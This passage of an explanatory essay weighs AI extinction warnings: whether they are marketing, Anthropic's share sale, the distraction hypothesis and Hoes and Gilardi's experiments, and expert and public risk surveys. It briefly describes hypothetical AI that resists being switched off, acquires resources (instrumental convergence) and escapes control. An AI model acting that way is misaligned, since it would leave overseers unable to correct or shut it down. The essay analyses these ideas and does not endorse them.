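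Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. A secret cartel would be unlikely to ask the government for permission, but a legal exemption is also what Andreessen's bootleggers would ask for. The suit should depend on whether the companies agreed to anything, since executives can say similar things in public without having made a deal.

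### What the warnings cost

The suit is one example of a setback that the advertising theory has to explain. Kantrowitz argued that if the warnings were marketing, they were "a massive failure". Politicians were already using them to call for hearings and for pauses in building data centres, while the companies had to grow quickly to justify their valuations. He thought the warnings could hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic's political problem will get worse before it gets better*, found that the documents for Anthropic's share sale showed the company was worried about regulation, and thought the worry was justified.

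The damage was smaller than Kantrowitz feared. According to AP, Anthropic raised about $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public offering on record, and its shares rose 17 per cent on the first day. Ten weeks of headlines about extinction had not put investors off. The headlines may even have impressed them, as Serazio would expect, but investors also had the company's rapid growth to consider, and nobody knows what the shares would have fetched otherwise.

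Kantrowitz also assumes that companies correctly predict the effects of their warnings, but a warning intended as marketing can fail. The argument is more persuasive when applied to Hubinger, who told the public two months before a share sale that his employer lacked a plan for its most important problem. A marketing department would probably not have approved that statement.

### Why motives do not settle the question

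People who disagreed about whether the speakers were sincere did not divide neatly over whether they were right.

| | Do the people giving the warnings believe them? | Is the forecast sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | They now seem to | No |
| Serazio | Possibly | The risks can be real |
| Marcus | At least some do | No |
| Kantrowitz | Many do | Nobody can quantify the risk |
| Sacks | He suspects an agenda | A legitimate worry, but exaggerated |

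Tobacco companies had a financial reason to deny that smoking was deadly, but medical research, not their motive, proved them wrong. Similarly, an AI company could profit from warning about a danger that turned out to be real. The blogger Scott Alexander, replying in October to the psychologist Steven Pinker, made an argument that readers can judge without knowing who profits from it: each generation of OpenAI's models had been more intelligent than the last, and there was no compelling reason to expect progress to stop just short of human level.

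Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but says he has never seen a sophisticated account of how they would then kill everyone. Coxon admitted that he found it very difficult to convey specific scenarios. This gap in the argument between superintelligence and extinction is a better reason to doubt a figure like Hubinger's than anything about Anthropic's share price.

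Motives matter more when the only evidence is the speaker's word. Hubinger gave a number without a calculation that others could check, so anyone who relies on it is trusting his judgement. Kantrowitz observed that adding a percentage makes a guess look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* called such estimates typical of Silicon Valley, where people are used to putting numbers on wild possibilities. But it also warned left-leaning critics against dismissing the whole subject as industry propaganda. People who already fear AI are also more likely to take a job making it safe, so a high estimate from one of them is weaker evidence than the same estimate from someone who started out sceptical.

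### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's head had signed the center's statement about extinction three and a half years earlier. The center objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. It also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary.

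This accusation could hold even if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, because the evidence against the company is its own warnings, taken as true. Sacks had argued the same way when he told Amodei to step aside. Coxon similarly wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first.

The usual defence is that if one company stops alone, it leaves the field to competitors who worry less. Yudkowsky used much the same argument in 2001. The argument has some force, but it holds only if having Anthropic in the lead makes the outcome safer. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence makes that harder to believe.

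The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, by the organisers' count. The signers included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who wants to prohibit superintelligence for now, and Pinker, who had spent the autumn arguing that AI might not be so dangerous. Some supporters of faster AI development signed too. The signers didn't have to agree about the chance of extinction, because they could call Anthropic reckless if they thought the danger was real or hypocritical if they thought it was imaginary.

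## Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms, and how wording changes answers

Another objection to extinction warnings applies even if the people giving them are sincere. Journalists, lawmakers and voters have limited attention, and the more they give to extinction, the less they may have for people whom AI systems already harm. Researchers who later tested this idea called it the distraction hypothesis.

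Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to the pause letter, which had cited their paper on language models, on 31 March 2023, three days after it appeared. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", they wrote on the DAIR Institute's website (2023). They said the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was a little unfair, since the letter had asked about propaganda and called for legal liability for harm. They also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" shifts responsibility from the companies to the machines.

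Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." In May, after Geoffrey Hinton warned about AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged people to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and focus on today's problems.

In June, the month after the extinction statement, a Nature editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A week later, The Washington Post ran an article about how elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse". Huw Price, who had co-founded the Cambridge centre, discussed both pieces in *Big bang, low bar* and replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before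 people can safely ignore it. That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as hypothetical, but it does not show that people can worry about extinction without neglecting other problems.

The critics claimed that extinction warnings might make the public care less about present harms, take up reporters' and lawmakers' time, draw money and students away from other work, or shift blame from companies to machines. Experimenters have mainly tested the first of these claims.

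### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reported three online experiments with preregistered hypotheses. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. All participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by political views and gender.

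Some participants saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in writing of similar quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. From May they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

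The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
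| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harms should be negative. Only one is negative, a fall of 0.42 points in May, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the fall. The published p-value suggests that the June estimate had a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

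The paper's title therefore makes a stronger claim than its results support. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes was also careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

The experiments have two larger limitations. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics were worried about years of coverage. The rating scale also did not force participants to choose between dangers, because they could give every one a ten. They rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, although human extinction would plainly be worse than biased software. Such ratings are weak evidence of what people would put first if they had to choose, as newspaper editors and parliaments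 do because front-page space and legislative time are limited.

### Evidence about governments and money

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the distraction argument into steps, including the claims that talk of existential risk made politicians focus on the future and that this focus took attention away from current harms. It finds both claims largely unsupported. It cites a 2023 review by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms, and concludes that attention to these harms had not fallen and had sometimes grown.

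This is useful evidence, but growing attention to present harms does not rule out distraction. People paid more attention to nearly everything about AI after the release of ChatGPT, and concern about discrimination might have grown even faster without the extinction statement.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, still treats the question as contested. It contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI obscure documented harms. The review accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple account of how warnings distract individuals, but says that the effects on political agendas, funding and regulators remain unresolved.

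British politics offers evidence both for and against the claim that extinction warnings distract from present harms. A House of Lords committee concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. At least some lawmakers, then, had heard the critics and agreed. On the other side, the clearest case of a public body keeping catastrophic risks in its remit while dropping a present harm is the government's AI Safety Institute, which dropped bias when it was renamed. But the renaming came during a wider political turn against "safety", so extinction warnings may have had little to do with it.

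There is even less evidence about funding. The philanthropic pledges Kamala Harris announced during the Bletchley summit covered work against discrimination, so some donors were moving towards work on present harms while extinction was in the headlines. A proper test would require tracking individual foundations' budgets to see whether those that began funding work on extinction cut their other grants.

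The article on the UN compact also criticises both camps for overlooking poorer countries. It notes that Kenya had misinformation wars before large language models existed. One of its authors had previously accused wealthy people of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". If that is right, moving attention from extinction to present harms would not be enough, because the ones that get attention may still be mostly those of rich countries.

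### What AI researchers estimated

Extinction warnings often include a number, and the most familiar is AI researchers' estimate of a 5 per cent risk. This estimate comes from AI Impacts, a project that surveys published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the project's 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part.

AI Impacts used three versions of its main question about extinction and gave each researcher at most one. In all three, it asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is close to Bostrom's definition of existential risk. But AI Impacts put the results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" The heading leaves out disempowerment, so AI Impacts itself narrowed the meaning before any journalist did.

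The versions of the question differed in the cause and the period. Researchers' median answer was 5 per cent when the cause was "future AI advances", and also when the disaster had to happen within a hundred years. The median was 10 per cent when the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

That last answer is illogical. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could lead to disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no one contradicted themselves. But the same gap had appeared in 2022, so it probably isn't due to chance. Naming a mechanism may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

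The means were much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers were very worried. For "future AI advances", the mean was 16.2 per cent. A separate question asked researchers to divide 100 per cent among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5 per cent, but the mean was 9 per cent. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the most pessimistic researchers' estimates.

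The survey also provides some evidence that taking extinction seriously had not stopped researchers from worrying about present harms. When AI Impacts listed eleven possible problems, 86 per cent of them thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem.

These answers are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentioned another round in 2024 but listed its results as still to come.

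### Forecasters, percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022. According to its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the two groups were experts on the dangers in question and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The experts' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The medians rose to 12 and 2.13 per cent when the question was whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then.

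The superforecasters' record is a reason to take their low figure seriously, but they did worse than the experts on the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts for three tests of language models. Superforecasters had given chances of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the scores that models went on to achieve, while experts had given 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Both groups underestimated progress. The experts' better forecasts on these tests don't show that they were right about extinction, since someone can predict how fast AI will improve and still misjudge how dangerous it will be.

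The institute also surveyed members of the public, and found that the format of a question could affect answers far more than its wording. In a sample of college graduates, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5 per cent. A follow-up survey asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning. The median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

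Neither answer is obviously people's true opinion. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely may write "1 per cent" or "5 per cent" because these look small, while examples such as lightning may push people towards tiny numbers. Most people probably have no figure in mind until asked for one. Public estimates of the probability of extinction are therefore nearly worthless as evidence about the risk, and weak evidence about public opinion.

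The Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, ran in May and June 2026. Experts considered a slow-progress scenario, in which AI remains an assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares some of their answers with those from the earlier surveys.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
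|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | 10% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |
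| Experts, 2026 | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity by 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |

The death toll in the last row is close to the one in California's definition of catastrophic risk. Using the same survey, a reporter could truthfully write that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 62 per cent, or at 2 per cent. Members of the public asked by the institute gave the smaller disaster only a 35 per cent chance. This could be because they had thought less about AI than the experts had, or because extinction stories had led them to overlook nearer dangers, as a critic might argue. Without an earlier survey for comparison, neither explanation is more likely than the other.

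### Agreeing with a statement

Polls often ask whether people agree with a statement instead of asking for a probability, and this can make the public look more frightened. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that 47.9 per cent of people in a 2023 American survey agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". But 57.2 per cent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. The figures add up to 105.1 per cent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 5 per cent agreed with both. The two beliefs are compatible, since people might control an AI and use it to kill everyone, but some respondents were probably inclined to agree with whatever they read.

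Pollsters have also asked people whether they agree with the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. Kestin and Soares (2026) collect the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, while in 2024 about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. As Bruce Schneier's reading of the statement showed, a person can agree that the risk should be a priority without thinking it is large.

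Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience at a public talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Kestin then put counterarguments to him. They asked AI Impacts' question about "future AI advances", but told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent before the talk and between 60 and 80 per cent afterwards.

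These figures are so far above the researchers' 5 per cent probably mostly because of who goes to a talk with that title. The added assumption also matters, just as a passenger would think a crash more likely if told to assume that nobody touches the brakes. Changes within the audience are more informative. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs. Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers, and people who have just heard a speaker's case may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

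### Why experts disagree

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the reasons behind experts' estimates of "P(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people who worked on or studied machine learning, and 111 answered. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others saw future AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself and resist control.

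The experts who worried least also knew least about the arguments. Sixty-three per cent of the sample had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or had heard only the name. This is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to stay switched on and acquire resources, and the case for extinction risk depends heavily on it. Field concluded that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That may help, as it seemed to with the newcomers at Harvard, but the survey can't show that ignorance causes the lack of concern. The lack of concern could instead cause the ignorance, because people who find the danger silly have less reason to read about it than people who find it alarming.

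Two of Field's results show again how much answers depend on the statement respondents are given. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both, which is a reasonable position. Quoting either figure alone could therefore give a false picture of the respondents' views. The response rate was 10 per cent, so neither figure is a reliable guide to the whole field.

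### Which messages work

Little research exists on which words an audience finds credible. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings had not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity with their own lives. They said concern rises when the message is instead about jobs, relationships or mental health, and reported that a test of messages on 1,063 people supported this.

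They work for campaign and policy organisations, so they were looking for messages that make people act, which are not necessarily the ones people believe. The finding still fits poorly with the distraction hypothesis, because if talk of lost jobs holds the public's attention better than talk of extinction, then extinction is not crowding out lost jobs. It also suggests that people who warn of extinction may be using the less effective message.

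Nobody seems to have published an experiment testing whether the phrase "existential risk" itself helps or hurts. Researchers would have to give randomly chosen groups the same text and change only that phrase, to "extinction" for some and "catastrophe" for others.

### Joining the two camps

Some researchers have tried to settle this dispute by connecting present harms with extinction. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Time, August 2023) that work on AI's current problems could help prevent the worst ones. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and others. Neither proposal changes the meaning of "existential risk", but two others apply the term more broadly.

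Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, borrowed Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which humanity would probably survive but which might lead countries to build and use worse weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that AI systems already in use could have a similar effect. For instance, governments that believe they are in an AI race may cooperate less, skip safety precautions and pay for autonomous weapons, even if no one builds a superintelligence.

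Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, described a second route to catastrophe besides the familiar "decisive" one, in which a superintelligence escapes control and destroys humanity fairly suddenly. In the "accumulative" route, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and weaken institutions until a shock that a healthy society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

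Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040 in which deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has destroyed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. To prevent this, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI and a network of regulators who each monitor one part of society and share what they find.

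Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. But COVID-19 shows only that trouble spreads quickly. The world recovered from it, partly because connected countries could share vaccines, whereas an existential catastrophe has to be permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many small harms and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and a reason to build better monitoring. That is sensible, but regulators would need to know what level of harm should alarm them, and Kasirzadeh leaves setting such thresholds to other work.

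Both proposals add possible causes of existential catastrophe without changing what counts as one, whereas Harris applied "existential" to harms that only one person might suffer. Bostrom's 2002 definition does not depend on how quickly the loss happens, so a slow collapse always qualified. Adding causes in principle makes the term clearer, because it separates the catastrophe from the single story about superintelligence that many people now associate with it.

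Almost anything that makes a society a little weaker could count as a risk factor for existential catastrophe, so the label means little without some idea of how much risk the factor adds. Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 5 per cent if there is a great-power war and 2 per cent if there is not, and the chance of war is one in five. The total risk is then 2.6 per cent, and preventing the war would lower it by 0.6 percentage points. Neither paper gives even a rough figure like this for deepfakes or facial recognition.

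The people who complained of distraction might not welcome the connection anyway. Gebru and her colleagues objected to exploitation and discrimination because they harm people now. A man wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition suffers the same injustice whether or not his case brings civilisation closer to collapse. Officials who ranked cases by how much they added to the risk of extinction would put his near the bottom.
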